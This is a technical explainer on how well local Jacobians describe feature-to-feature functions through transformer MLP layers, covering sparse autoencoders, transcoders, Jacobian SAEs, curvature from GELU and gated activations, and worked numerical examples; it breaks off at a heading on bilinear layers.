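# How well local Jacobians describe feature-to-feature functions through MLP layers

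## Features, MLP layers and the function between two features

Mechanistic interpretability research studies a neural network's weights and internal activations to explain how it computes its outputs. In a language model, much of this computation happens in multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers. Researchers often describe an MLP layer's inputs and outputs in terms of features, which are directions learned from data that each tend to correspond to one recognisable concept. The usual shortcut for explaining how the input features produce the output features is to compute the Jacobian, a matrix containing the derivative, or slope, of each output feature with respect to each input feature at one particular input.

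A slope describes a function near one point. It may or may not still describe the function after a large change or on a different input, and for the MLP layers of trained language models this has to be measured.

### What an MLP layer computes

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each token from layer to layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe that vector as a shared channel to which every component adds its output. Attention modules mainly move information between tokens. MLP layers work on each token separately, and in the standard design they compute

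$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\varphi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 .$$

The matrix $W_1$ maps the input vector $x$ to a much longer vector with one entry for each neuron. The function $\varphi$ then acts on each entry separately, and $W_2$ maps the result back to the original length. The Pythia models, a family of small open models widely used in interpretability research, use the GELU as $\varphi$. The GELU is a smooth function that returns nearly zero for clearly negative inputs and nearly the input itself for clearly positive ones.

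Without $\varphi$, the layer would just multiply its input by the matrix $W_2W_1$ and add a constant, so its Jacobian would be the same at every input. So $\varphi$ is the only source of curvature in this design. Many newer models have a second source, the product in a gated MLP. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) studies gated MLPs, in which each neuron computes two linear projections of the input, $g$ and $u$, and outputs $\varphi(g)\,u$. This product can curve even where $\varphi$ is straight, because both factors can vary with the input.

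### Sparse autoencoders

Neurons look like the obvious units in which to describe all this, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find better units. It rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The encoder first computes a raw score for each feature in the dictionary, and an activation rule then sets most of the scores to zero. What survives is the feature's activation, a number that says how strongly the feature is present at that token. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results. In symbols,

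$$s = \text{rule}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,s + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and training pushes it towards $x$. To give an idea of the sizes, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, treat a dictionary of about 32,000 features for a vector of length 1,000 as typical, and their autoencoders usually keep 32 features active at a token.

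The activation rule deserves more attention than it might seem to, because it is the last thing that happens before a feature at the MLP's output gets its value. Early SAEs used the ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero and leaves the others alone. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, explain what goes wrong with a toy example. When a feature is absent its raw score is low, though not always below zero, and the ReLU lets the small positive scores through as false positives. One can shift all the scores down until the false positives disappear, but then the features that really are present come out too weak. Their alternative is the JumpReLU:

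$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each feature has its own learned threshold $\theta$. If the threshold is 2, a raw score of 2.1 gives an activation of 2.1, and a raw score of 1.9 gives an activation of 0.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) uses a different rule, TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest scores at each token and sets the rest to zero. TopK also has a jump, but its threshold is not fixed and depends on the scores of all the other features at that token. A feature whose raw score does not change can therefore switch off because another feature's score rises past it.

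### Two autoencoders or one transcoder

To study an MLP layer with SAEs, researchers train one SAE on the layer's input vectors and another on its output vectors. Features in the first SAE's dictionary are called upstream features, and those in the second are called downstream features. The original MLP stays between the two SAEs, with its neurons and nonlinearity unchanged.

A transcoder is a replacement for an MLP that is much wider than the original and has only a few hidden units active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give it the same encoder and decoder equations as a ReLU autoencoder and change only the target, so that it learns to reproduce the MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reproducing its own input as an SAE does. Each hidden unit is a feature with an encoder vector, which determines from the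 layer's input how active the feature is, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the layer's output. One feature in the small model GPT-2 is most strongly linked to the tokens "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so it seems to represent Polish surnames.

With a pair of SAEs, one can find which upstream features a given downstream feature depends on, and by how much. According to Farnik and colleagues, a transcoder feature shows that the MLP does some computation related to a concept. A transcoder doesn't have separate input and output features to connect, but one can still differentiate it as a whole and check whether its slopes match those of the MLP it replaces.

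### The feature-to-feature function

Now take one token of one text, and pick one upstream feature and one downstream feature. On this input the upstream feature has some activation $s_j$. Change it to another value $t$ and leave every other upstream feature as it was. The decoder turns this into a shift of the MLP's input along the feature's direction $d_j$. Run the shifted vector through the MLP, and the downstream encoder computes the raw score

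$$r_i(t) = e_i \cdot \text{MLP}\big(\hat{x} + (t - s_j)\,d_j\big) + b_i ,$$

where $e_i$ is the downstream feature's row of encoder weights and $b_i$ its bias. The activation rule then turns the raw score into an activation. The activation, as a function of $t$, is the feature-to-feature function, which Farnik and colleagues define in essentially this way. The Jacobian entry for the pair is the slope of this function at $t = s_j$, the value the upstream feature actually has.

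The formula contains $\hat{x}$, which includes the contributions of all the other upstream features. The activations of those other features are the context, so a pair of features has one function for each context in which the two might occur. These functions also depend on the dictionaries. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs with the same design and training data, but different random initializations, often share fewer than half their features. A feature-to-feature function is therefore a property of an MLP together with two particular dictionaries, and another pair of dictionaries could give more or less linear functions for the same layer.

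A token with 32 active features on each side of the MLP has 1,024 of these functions. Tracing each function over its whole range would require running the MLP many times, whereas the Jacobian reduces each to a single number. The amount of information lost depends on the form of the function.

Some functions are close to linear over the range of activations that occur. For these, the Jacobian entry and the current value are enough to describe the function across that range.

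Other functions have a threshold. The downstream feature stays at zero until the upstream feature is strong enough, then jumps, and then rises or falls along a straight line. The jump comes from the downstream activation rule. Suppose the raw score is $1.5 + 0.5t$, where $t$ is the upstream activation, and the threshold is 2. When $t$ is 2.5, the downstream activation is 2.75 and the slope is 0.5. Extrapolating from that slope predicts that removing the upstream feature would lower the downstream activation to 1.5. The actual result is zero, because 1.5 is below the threshold, which the slope at 2.5 doesn't reflect.

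Some functions depend strongly on context. The same two features can be tightly linked when a third feature is present, and barely linked, or linked with the opposite sign, when it is absent. Functions of any shape can depend on context in this way, including linear ones. Farnik and colleagues sort their functions into linear ones, JumpReLU-like ones and those that are neither. Since each function they sort belongs to a single context, a pair of features could count as linear every time even if its slope changed completely from one text to the next.

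### Straight on each input, different between inputs

The function between two features may be a straight line on each input, when one upstream feature changes and everything else is fixed, yet have a different slope on different inputs. The two properties therefore need different experiments. To test whether the function is straight, one changes a single upstream feature by a large amount on one input and compares the result with the change predicted from the slope. To test whether the slope is constant, one computes it for the same pair of features on many inputs and measures how much it varies.

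The function between two features can be linear on every input and still have different slopes on different inputs. Suppose a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(A + 5B - 4)$, where $A$ and $B$ are the activations of two upstream features, $A$ ranges from 0 to 3, and $B$ is either 0 or 1. When $B$ is 1, the output is $A + 1$, a straight line with slope 1. When $B$ is 0, the output is zero over the whole range of $A$, so the slope is 0. Varying $A$ on thousands of inputs would never reveal a bend, but a slope measured on an input with $B$ present would be badly wrong on an input without it.

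Gated MLPs have this behaviour more or less built in. Suppose feature $A$ affects only the projection $u$ of some neuron, and feature $B$ only the projection $g$. Then the neuron's output $\varphi(g)\,u$ is exactly linear in $A$ for any value of $B$, with a slope proportional to $\varphi(g)$, which depends on $B$. In trained models, a feature will usually affect both projections a little, so the separation will be less clean.

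The implication also fails in the other direction. In the threshold example, the slope is 0.5 on every input where the upstream activation is above 1. If the upstream activation is always between 2 and 3 in real text, and the formula for the raw score stays the same, the measured slopes will all be equal, but the prediction for removing the feature will still be wrong on every one of those inputs.

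### Why people who draw circuits need both answers

In interpretability research, a circuit is a graph that describes how a model produces some behaviour. Its nodes can be features, and its edges show which features influence which others. Many published edge weights are slopes, or slopes multiplied by activations. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) builds circuits from SAE features and uses gradients to estimate the effect of each feature. When only a single input is available, it estimates the effect of setting the feature's activation to zero, which is a large change. If the activation is 2.5, an estimate from the slope there is accurate only if the function is roughly straight between 2.5 and 0.

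In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build graphs that connect transcoder features in different layers. They define an edge as the source feature's activation times the derivative of the target feature's raw score. They compute it for one prompt, with the attention patterns and normalisation factors frozen at their values on that prompt. The resulting model reproduces the original exactly on that prompt, and they liken it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and becomes less accurate further away. They therefore test their graphs by changing features and checking the downstream effects. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends the same caution with gradient scores in general. It treats an edge with a high score as a candidate that should then be checked by intervening on the model.

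Interventions on a single prompt can reveal a bend or a jump in the function between two features, but they can't establish that the edge between those features holds on other inputs. Dunefsky and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an experiment on one input shows that an upstream feature for Polish surnames is important for some downstream feature. On other inputs, a feature for English surnames might have the same effect, and the Polish feature might sometimes be active when the downstream feature isn't. A graph from one input can't rule out either possibility. Dunefsky and colleagues also point out that the slope through an MLP varies with the input, so multiplying it by the feature's activation gives a number that applies only to that input. Averaging over many inputs gives a more general result, but it no longer describes what happened on any one of them.

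Evidence from attention, the other main component of a transformer, suggests that the worry is a practical one. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt in a standard test, in which a model has to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. In the three models it covers, no single circuit accounts for the task. The circuits change systematically with the structure of the prompt and fall into clusters. A circuit from one prompt can therefore fail to apply to another prompt for the same task, though these results don't establish how much the slopes through an MLP vary.

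## How the Jacobian between features is computed

A change in an upstream feature passes through the upstream decoder, the MLP and the downstream encoder before it reaches a downstream feature. By the chain rule, the slope of the whole path is the product of the slopes of its steps. Farnik and colleagues worked out this product by hand for the ungated MLPs of GPT-2 and Pythia. Almost everything in their formula is a fixed weight of the model or the two SAEs.

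### The chain rule, step by step

Raise the activation $s_j$ of an upstream feature by a small amount $\epsilon$. The MLP's input moves by $\epsilon\,d_j$, where $d_j$ is the feature's decoder direction. Call the input to neuron $\ell$ $z_\ell$ and its row of weights in $W_1$ $w_\ell$. Then $z_\ell$ moves by $\epsilon\,(w_\ell\cdot d_j)$. The neuron's output moves by that amount times $\varphi'(z_\ell)$, the slope of the activation function at the neuron's current input. The neuron adds its output to the MLP's output along a direction $v_\ell$, a column of $W_2$, and the downstream encoder multiplies the result by its row $e_i$. Summing over all the neurons and dividing by $\epsilon$ gives

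$$J_{ij} = \sum_{\ell}\,(e_i\cdot v_\ell)\;\varphi'(z_\ell)\;(w_\ell\cdot d_j).$$

This formula gives the slope of the downstream feature's raw score, before the activation rule is applied. If the feature is on, its activation equals its raw score, so the rule has a slope of 1 and the Jacobian entry equals the slope from the formula. If the feature is off, its activation stays at zero under a small change, so the Jacobian entry is 0.

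Each neuron contributes a product of three numbers: how strongly the upstream feature drives it, how steeply it responds at its current input, and how much its output affects the downstream score. An MLP has thousands of neurons, and their contributions can have opposite signs and cancel.

The same formula for all the active features at once is

$$J_{\text{active}} = E_{\text{act}}\,W_2\;\operatorname{diag}\big(\varphi'(z)\big)\;W_1\,D_{\text{act}} .$$

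Here $E_{\text{act}}$ contains the encoder rows of the active downstream features, and $D_{\text{act}}$ contains the decoder columns of the active upstream features. The middle matrix is diagonal because $\varphi$ acts on each neuron separately, and its diagonal entries are the neurons' slopes.

For Pythia, $\varphi$ is the GELU, which *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) defines as $z$ times the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Its slope is about −0.01 at $z=-3$, exactly 0.5 at $z=0$ and about 1.01 at $z=3$, and it always stays between −0.13 and 1.13. The diagonal matrix scales each neuron's contribution to the Jacobian by this slope, so a neuron with a clearly negative input contributes almost nothing, and one with a clearly positive input contributes almost its full weight.

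### What changes from one input to another

The text determines which features are active, and so which rows and columns go into $E_{\text{act}}$ and $D_{\text{act}}$. But once a particular pair of features is active, the diagonal matrix is the only thing in the formula that still depends on the input. Collecting the fixed weights into one coefficient per neuron makes this easier to see:

$$J_{ij}=\sum_\ell c_\ell\,\varphi'(z_\ell),\qquad c_\ell=(e_i\cdot v_\ell)(w_\ell\cdot d_j).$$

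The coefficients $c_\ell$ are the same on every input, so if the slope between two active features differs from one text to another, the whole difference comes from neurons whose $\varphi'(z_\ell)$ differs. A neuron with a coefficient near zero can switch on or off with almost no effect on the slope. If a few neurons with large coefficients account for most of the slope, it will stay about the same only as long as those neurons stay in the same state.

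$z$ can be computed from either the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ or the original vector $x$. The definition of the feature-to-feature function uses $\hat{x}$ as the MLP's input. Farnik and colleagues first trained their SAEs this way, but training was unstable because every change to the upstream SAE also changed the downstream SAE's data. They switched to running the MLP on $x$, which they also consider more faithful to the model. The Jacobians at $x$ and $\hat{x}$ have the same outer matrices, but their diagonals can differ by an amount that depends on how far the reconstruction error moves the neurons' inputs.

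The formula covers only the MLP, but in a transformer a skip connection also adds the vector from before the MLP to the MLP's output. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) extended the formula to include this connection in a toy model with 216,000 parameters, after replacing the normalization step before the MLP with a function that takes less computation to differentiate. The skip connection adds the term $E_{\text{act}}D_{\text{act}}$ to the Jacobian. For any pair of active features this term is constant, so it can shift a slope but can't make it vary.

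### Why a 32-by-32 block is enough

The full Jacobian has a row for every downstream feature in the dictionary and a column for every upstream feature. With 32,000 features on each side, that is about a billion entries for one token. Farnik and colleagues take 1,000 tokens as a typical training batch, which makes about a trillion entries. At four bytes per entry, the matrices would take up around four terabytes of memory.

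Nearly all of those entries are zero because, with TopK SAEs, only $k$ features are active on each side at any token, so at most $k\times k$ entries can be nonzero. For $k=32$, this leaves 1,024 entries per token, a millionth of the full matrix, and reduces the four terabytes to about four megabytes.

The downstream activation rule already makes the slopes of inactive downstream features zero, but the upstream side needs an extra step. Raising the activation of an inactive upstream feature would shift the MLP's input, so the slope with respect to that feature is generally not zero. Farnik and colleagues therefore apply TopK to the upstream activations a second time, before the decoder. This doesn't change the activations, because only $k$ of them were nonzero already, but it makes the derivative with respect to every other feature zero. They justify this step by arguing that switching on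 another feature would give the upstream SAE more than $k$ active features, which it can never produce.

The mask therefore discards every feature that is off, which in this example means 31,968 of the 32,000 on each side. The Jacobian doesn't show what effect an upstream feature that is off would have if it turned on, or which downstream features that are off are close to their thresholds.

Other activation rules produce the same kind of mask, but their blocks are harder to work with. Farnik points out in a 2025 LessWrong post announcing *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* that TopK gives every token a block of the same size. Under a rule such as JumpReLU, the number of active features varies between tokens, so the code has to handle blocks of different sizes and the researcher has to decide how much weight to give each token in training.

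### What it costs

Farnik and colleagues needed a fast formula because they compute the Jacobian at every training step. Their Jacobian SAEs are the usual pair of SAEs around an MLP, but trained together so that most of the slopes between their features stay close to zero. The loss that training minimises is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(x,\hat{x}) + \text{MSE}(y,\hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}| ,$$

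where $y$ is the MLP's output and MSE is the mean squared error of a reconstruction. The last term is the average size of a slope in the active block, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that sets how heavily training penalises large slopes.

Standard software can differentiate the function automatically, but it would need a separate backward pass through the layer for each of the $k$ active downstream features. The closed formula needs three matrix multiplications: $E_{\text{act}}$ by $W_2$, $W_1$ by $D_{\text{act}}$, and one to combine the two results. The diagonal matrix adds very little work because, as Fillingham and colleagues note, a program can store it as a vector and scale each row of the neighbouring matrix by the corresponding entry.

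Computing the Jacobian can take even less compute when the SAEs are already trained. The products of the encoder with $W_2$ and of $W_1$ with the decoder are then fixed, so one can calculate them once for the whole dictionary and look up the rows and columns needed at each token.

To measure the effect on training time, Farnik and colleagues trained ten Jacobian pairs and ten ordinary SAEs on Pythia-70m, using 100 million tokens and one consumer graphics card. A Jacobian pair took 72 minutes on average and an ordinary SAE took 33. Two ordinary SAEs would take about 66 minutes, so the Jacobian seems to add only about six minutes per pair.

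### Gated MLPs

Most recent models don't use the MLP design that this formula assumes. According to *Prox* (2026), gated layers have largely replaced the older ReLU and GELU layers, and the most common kind is SwiGLU. Its activation function is the SiLU, a smooth curve similar to the GELU. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU. All thirteen models in Shabalin and Piotrowski's study have gated MLPs.

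In matrix form, a gated MLP is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_g x)\odot W_u x\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, $\sigma$ is the activation function, and $W_g x$ and $W_u x$ are the projections $g$ and $u$. By the product rule, its Jacobian has two terms:

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = W_{\text{down}}\big[\operatorname{diag}(\sigma(g))\,W_u + \operatorname{diag}(\sigma'(g)\odot u)\,W_g\big].$$

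Shabalin and Piotrowski use this expression to compare MLPs with transcoders. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) reach the same expression in *Chaos in reason*, a study of how small disturbances grow inside language models. Both differentiate the MLP's output vector with respect to its input vector. Multiplying the resulting Jacobian by $E_{\text{act}}$ on the left and $D_{\text{act}}$ on the right gives the slopes between SAE features, as before. The full calculation takes four large matrix multiplications, one more than the ungated formula.

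An upstream feature can now affect a neuron by changing $u$ or by changing $g$. The effect through $u$ depends on the current value of the gate, $\sigma(g)$, and the effect through $g$ depends on the gate's slope and the current value of $u$. As in the ungated case, only the diagonal matrices depend on the input. But their entries have no fixed range, whereas the GELU's slope always lies between −0.13 and 1.13.

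When a neuron has $g=4$, the gate's value is close to 4 and its slope is close to 1. If one unit of an upstream feature adds 0.5 to $g$ and 0.2 to $u$, the slope of the neuron's output with respect to that feature is about $4\times0.2 + u\times0.5$. This is 2.3 when $u$ is 3 and −0.7 when $u$ is −3, so the slope can change sign while the gate stays in the same state. Both cases are realistic, since Shabalin and Piotrowski find that when gated neurons are strongly active, $g$ is usually positive, while positive and negative values of $u$ are about equally common.

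Farnik and colleagues' code handles only ungated MLPs, though they expect extending it to gated ones to be fairly easy. The algebra is easy, but having the right formula for the slopes doesn't settle whether Jacobian SAEs would still find sparse connections in gated models. A commenter on Farnik's post raised this harder question, given some evidence that transcoders work less well on gated models.

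### A worked example

An ungated MLP with two ReLU neurons is enough to show the formula at work, and also three ways in which a slope can mislead. Let $a$ and $b$ be the activations of two upstream features. One neuron receives $a+2$ and the other receives $a+b-1$, and the downstream encoder gives their outputs weights of 0.5 and 2. Since activations are never negative, the first neuron is always on, and the raw score of the downstream feature is

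$$p = 0.5\,(a+2) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(a+b-1) = 1 + 0.5a + 2\,\text{ReLU}(a+b-1).$$

The downstream feature's activation equals $p$ when $p$ is above 1.2 and is zero otherwise. Before the upstream mask, the closed formula gives

$$J = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & \delta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5+2\delta & 2\delta\end{pmatrix},$$

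where $\delta$ is 1 if $a+b$ is greater than 1, and 0 if it is less. The slope with respect to $a$ is therefore 2.5 when the second neuron is on and 0.5 when it is off. The other entry is the slope with respect to $b$, which the mask sets to zero whenever $b$ is absent.

| $a$ | $b$ | Slope for $a$ | New value of $a$ | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
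| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −3.75 | −2.75 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

At $a=1$ and $b=3$, the second neuron receives an input of 3. Removing $a$ lowers this to 2, so the neuron stays on throughout. The downstream activation falls from 7.5 to 5, exactly as the slope predicts.

At $a=2$ and $b=0$ the slope is again 2.5, but now only $a$ keeps the second neuron on. Lowering $a$ from 2 to 1 reduces the downstream activation by 2.5 and switches that neuron off. Lowering $a$ further, from 1 to 0.5, reduces the activation by only 0.25. The total reduction is 2.75 instead of the 3.75 predicted from the slope. The raw score ends at 1.25, still above the threshold, so the whole error comes from the bend in the MLP's function at $a=1$.

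The error at $a=0.8$ and $b=0$ has a different cause. The second neuron is off and stays off as $a$ goes to zero, so there is no bend on the way. The raw score falls from 1.4 to 1.0, exactly the predicted drop of 0.4. But 1.0 is below the threshold of 1.2, so the downstream feature switches off and its activation drops by the full 1.4. Comparing the raw scores before and after a change is therefore a simple way to tell a bend from a threshold. In circuit graphs like those of Ameisen and colleagues, edges end at raw scores, so an edge here would give the exact change in score but would not show that the feature switches off.

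If $a$ stays at 0.8 and $b$ rises from 0 to 3, the second neuron activates and the slope with respect to $a$ rises from 0.5 to 2.5. With $b$ at 3, the downstream activation is a straight line in $a$ over its whole range, so the slope exactly predicts the effect of removing $a$. The slope is accurate on this input, but it is five times the slope at the same value of $a$ when $b$ is absent.

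## Where curvature comes from inside the MLP

In the two-neuron example, a single bend was enough to spoil a prediction. A real MLP layer has thousands of neurons with a bend in each, but Farnik and colleagues estimate second derivatives close to zero for most of the feature-to-feature functions they sample. Much of this straightness follows from how features spread over neurons. The arithmetic of that spread also explains why a nearly straight function can have a very different slope on another input. This arithmetic covers only the downstream raw score, before the activation rule adds its jump.

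### Curvature along one feature

Curvature here means the second derivative, the rate at which a slope changes. Two abbreviations make it easier to compute. Let $m_{\ell j}=w_\ell\cdot d_j$ be the distance that one unit of upstream feature $j$ moves the input of neuron $\ell$, and let $q_\ell=e_i\cdot v_\ell$ be the weight of that neuron's output in the downstream raw score. The slope from the previous section is then

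$$J_{ij}=\sum_\ell q_\ell\, m_{\ell j}\,\varphi'(z_\ell).$$

Only $\varphi'(z_\ell)$ depends on $s_j$, and its rate of change is $\varphi''(z_\ell)\,m_{\ell j}$, so the slope changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial^2 r_i}{\partial s_j^2}=\sum_\ell q_\ell\, m_{\ell j}^2\,\varphi''(z_\ell).$$

Farnik and colleagues derive a formula only for the slope and estimate the second derivative numerically, using steps of 0.005. Differentiating that formula gives the second derivative in closed form.

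A GELU neuron is strongly curved only when its input $z$ is near zero. Its second derivative is $\varphi''(z)=(2-z^2)\,n(z)$, where $n$ is the standard normal density. This is 0.80 at $z=0$, 0.24 at $z=\pm1$, −0.11 at $z=\pm2$ and −0.03 at $z=\pm3$.

Suppose a feature affects only one neuron, with both weights equal to 1 and the neuron's input at zero. The slope is 0.5 and the curvature is 0.80. If the feature rises by one unit, the linear estimate of the output's increase is 0.5, but the true increase is 0.84, so the linear estimate misses about 40% of the change.

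### Spreading a feature over many neurons

In *Some additional SAE thoughts*, Hoagy Cunningham describes a worry that features involving many neurons can't be where an MLP's interesting computation happens. An MLP's new computation happens in its nonlinearity, but a feature that acts on many neurons changes each one only slightly, and each neuron is almost linear over such a small change.

Cunningham takes a direction of length 1 in neuron space with equal weights on $n$ neurons, so each weight is $1/\sqrt n$. Cunningham reads the output along the same direction and plots the result for 100 neurons, which looks almost like a straight line.

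The two formulas show why. With all the inputs at zero,

$$\text{slope}=n\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\cdot 0.5=0.5,\qquad \text{curvature}=n\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\cdot 0.80=\frac{0.80}{\sqrt n}.$$

The curvature has an extra factor of $1/\sqrt n$ because it depends on the square of $m_{\ell j}$. For 100 neurons, the slope is still 0.5, but the curvature is 0.08. Raising the feature by one unit now adds 0.54, and the slope accounts for all but about 7% of that.

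Cunningham no longer accepts the worry, because scaling the feature up by $\sqrt n$ makes the function curved again. The function for $n$ neurons is $\sqrt n\,\varphi(x/\sqrt n)$, which is a single neuron's curve enlarged $\sqrt n$ times in both directions. With 100 neurons, raising the feature by 10 raises each neuron's input by 1. The slope predicts that the output will rise by 5, but it rises by 8.4, so the prediction is again about 40% too low. Cunningham had implicitly assumed that the feature would need to grow by a factor of $n$, or 100 here. A factor of 10 is much more manageable, and a layer can use many such features as long as only a few are active at once.

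How straight a function is therefore depends on how far the feature moves each neuron's input over the range of activations that occur, compared with the width of the GELU's bend. The number of neurons alone doesn't determine it. In Farnik and colleagues' SAEs, each decoder direction has length 1 at the MLP's input, but $W_1$ can stretch it. If $W_1$ stretches a direction to length 4 and spreads it evenly over 4,096 neurons, an activation of 2.5 moves each neuron's input by about 0.16, which is well within the range where a GELU is nearly straight.

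Real features won't have equal weights, but if the input weights and the output weights each form a vector of length 1, the curvature can't exceed 0.80 times the largest input weight $|m_{\ell j}|$. Strong curvature therefore requires a large input weight on at least one neuron. A feature whose largest input weight is 0.5 can have a curvature of at most 0.40, however many neurons it affects.

### Cancellation, and the effect of other active features

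The √n argument also needs weights that mostly have the same sign. Cunningham points out that when a direction has equal numbers of positive and negative weights, the nonlinearities cancel, and that an uneven mixture weakens the bend without removing it. For the GELU the cancellation is exact when the neurons start at zero, because

$$\varphi(z)-\varphi(-z)=z.$$

With 50 weights of 0.1 and 50 of −0.1, the function is a straight line with slope 0.5, and scaling the feature up doesn't restore any curvature. With 75 positive and 25 negative weights, the curvature is 0.04 instead of 0.08.

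Cunningham concludes that a feature's weights on the neurons should be mostly positive or mostly negative for the layer to compute something new from it. This reduces the number of useful features because, although a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, most of them have a roughly even mix of positive and negative weights.

In Cunningham's example, the input is changed and the output is read along the same direction. For two different features, the only weight signs that affect curvature are those of the output weights $q_\ell$, since $m_{\ell j}^2$ is never negative. The slope depends on the signs of the products $q_\ell m_{\ell j}$. A pair of features can therefore have a large slope and very little curvature, or the reverse.

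Other active features straighten the function further, because they put different neurons at different points on the GELU. Cunningham tested this in a simulated layer of 100 neurons with random features. He varied one feature while others were active and compared how well a straight line and a quadratic predicted the output. When each feature used more neurons, fewer active features were enough to remove most of the quadratic's advantage.

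If the neurons' inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the average of $\varphi''$ is 0.21 instead of 0.80, while the average slope remains 0.5. In the example with 100 equal weights, this would lower the curvature from 0.08 to about 0.02.

### How one feature changes another's slope

Cunningham is careful to say that these tests don't measure linearity in the full sense. A linear function has to satisfy $f(ax+by)=af(x)+bf(y)$, so the effects of two inputs must add up. Varying one feature tests only the weaker property $f(ax)=af(x)$, called homogeneity. To find out how two features combine, one has to differentiate the slope for feature $j$ with respect to a second upstream feature $k$:

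$$H_{jk}=\frac{\partial J_{ij}}{\partial s_k}=\sum_\ell q_\ell\, m_{\ell j}\,m_{\ell k}\,\varphi''(z_\ell).$$

$H_{jk}$ is the mixed derivative. If it is 0.3, raising feature $k$ by a small amount $\epsilon$ raises the downstream feature's slope with respect to feature $j$ by $0.3\epsilon$. A neuron contributes only if both features change its input, its output affects the downstream feature, and its activation function is curved at its current input. Setting $k=j$ gives the curvature along feature $j$.

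*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) uses mixed derivatives similarly, to measure how one input to a neural network changes the importance of another. It also shows how a mixed derivative at a single input can be misleading. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the bends, where they are undefined. In the worked example with two ReLU neurons, the mixed derivative was zero both before and after $b$ changed the slope for $a$, because the slope changed only at the bend between them.

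Smooth networks can have the same problem. Janizek and colleagues consider a network that gives a high output when exactly one of two inputs is on. Its output is flat around all four input combinations, so the mixed derivative is zero at each of them, even though the inputs interact. To capture the interaction, they replace any ReLUs with a smooth approximation and add up mixed derivatives along a path from a baseline to the actual input.

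### Why a new input can change the slope so much

For small changes, the change in slope is approximately

$$\Delta J_{ij}\approx\sum_k H_{jk}\,\Delta s_k .$$

When an experiment changes only feature $j$, this sum has one term. A new text can switch off the 31 other active features and switch on 31 different ones, which adds 62 terms. Each may be as small as the first, but together they can move every neuron to a different part of its curve.

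In the earlier example of 100 neurons with equal weights, if a new input has ten more active features and each raises every neuron's input by 0.1, all the neurons' inputs rise from 0 to 1. The slope for the original feature then rises from 0.5 to 1.08. If the ten features lower the neurons' inputs instead, the slope falls to −0.08. Yet the output is nearly a straight-line function of the original feature in both cases. In the first case, raising that feature by one unit changes its slope only from 1.08 to 1.10.

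It is unlikely that ten features would all push every neuron in the same direction, so a random version is more informative. Suppose that all the input and output weights are 0.1 or −0.1 at random, and that 32 upstream features are active, each at 3.5. The neurons' inputs then have a standard deviation of about 2, and simple averages over the GELU give the typical sizes:

| Quantity in the random example | Typical size |
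|---|---|
| Slope between two features | 0.07 |
| Change in slope when the upstream feature goes from 3.5 to 0 | 0.014 |
| Change in slope when different features are active | 0.07 |

Using the slope to predict the effect of removing the feature would give an error of around 10%. But the slope typically changes by as much as its own size from one input to another, so its value on one is a poor predictor of its value on the other.

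With random weights, most slopes are small because positive and negative contributions largely cancel. If every product $q_\ell m_{\ell j}$ is positive, the slope is about 0.5, and a new set of active features still changes it by only about 0.07. This suggests that strong connections should vary less between inputs, relative to their size, than weak ones. But trained weights aren't random, and the features that occur together in real text aren't independent, so we can't infer from this example how much real slopes vary.

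In the random example, each feature accounts for about 3% of the total movement at a neuron. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measured this share in a model with 33 million parameters trained on simple stories. It used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that uses one set of features to reconstruct several layers. The largest feature at a neuron supplied 30% of the movement on average. A single feature can therefore move some neurons much further than the random example assumes, which leaves room for more curvature.

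Most of a neuron's movement still came from features other than the largest one. Keeping only the largest feature at each neuron in the model's second layer retained just 10% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered. Adding a penalty during training raised the largest feature's share of the movement from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. In the formula for $H_{jk}$, fewer neurons would then have two large factors $m_{\ell j}$ and $m_{\ell k}$, so slopes should depend less on context. The share of movement is only a rough guide to this, because two features can both move a neuron a long way without interacting if the neuron is on a straight part of its activation curve.

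### Bilinear layers, where the function is exactly quadratic

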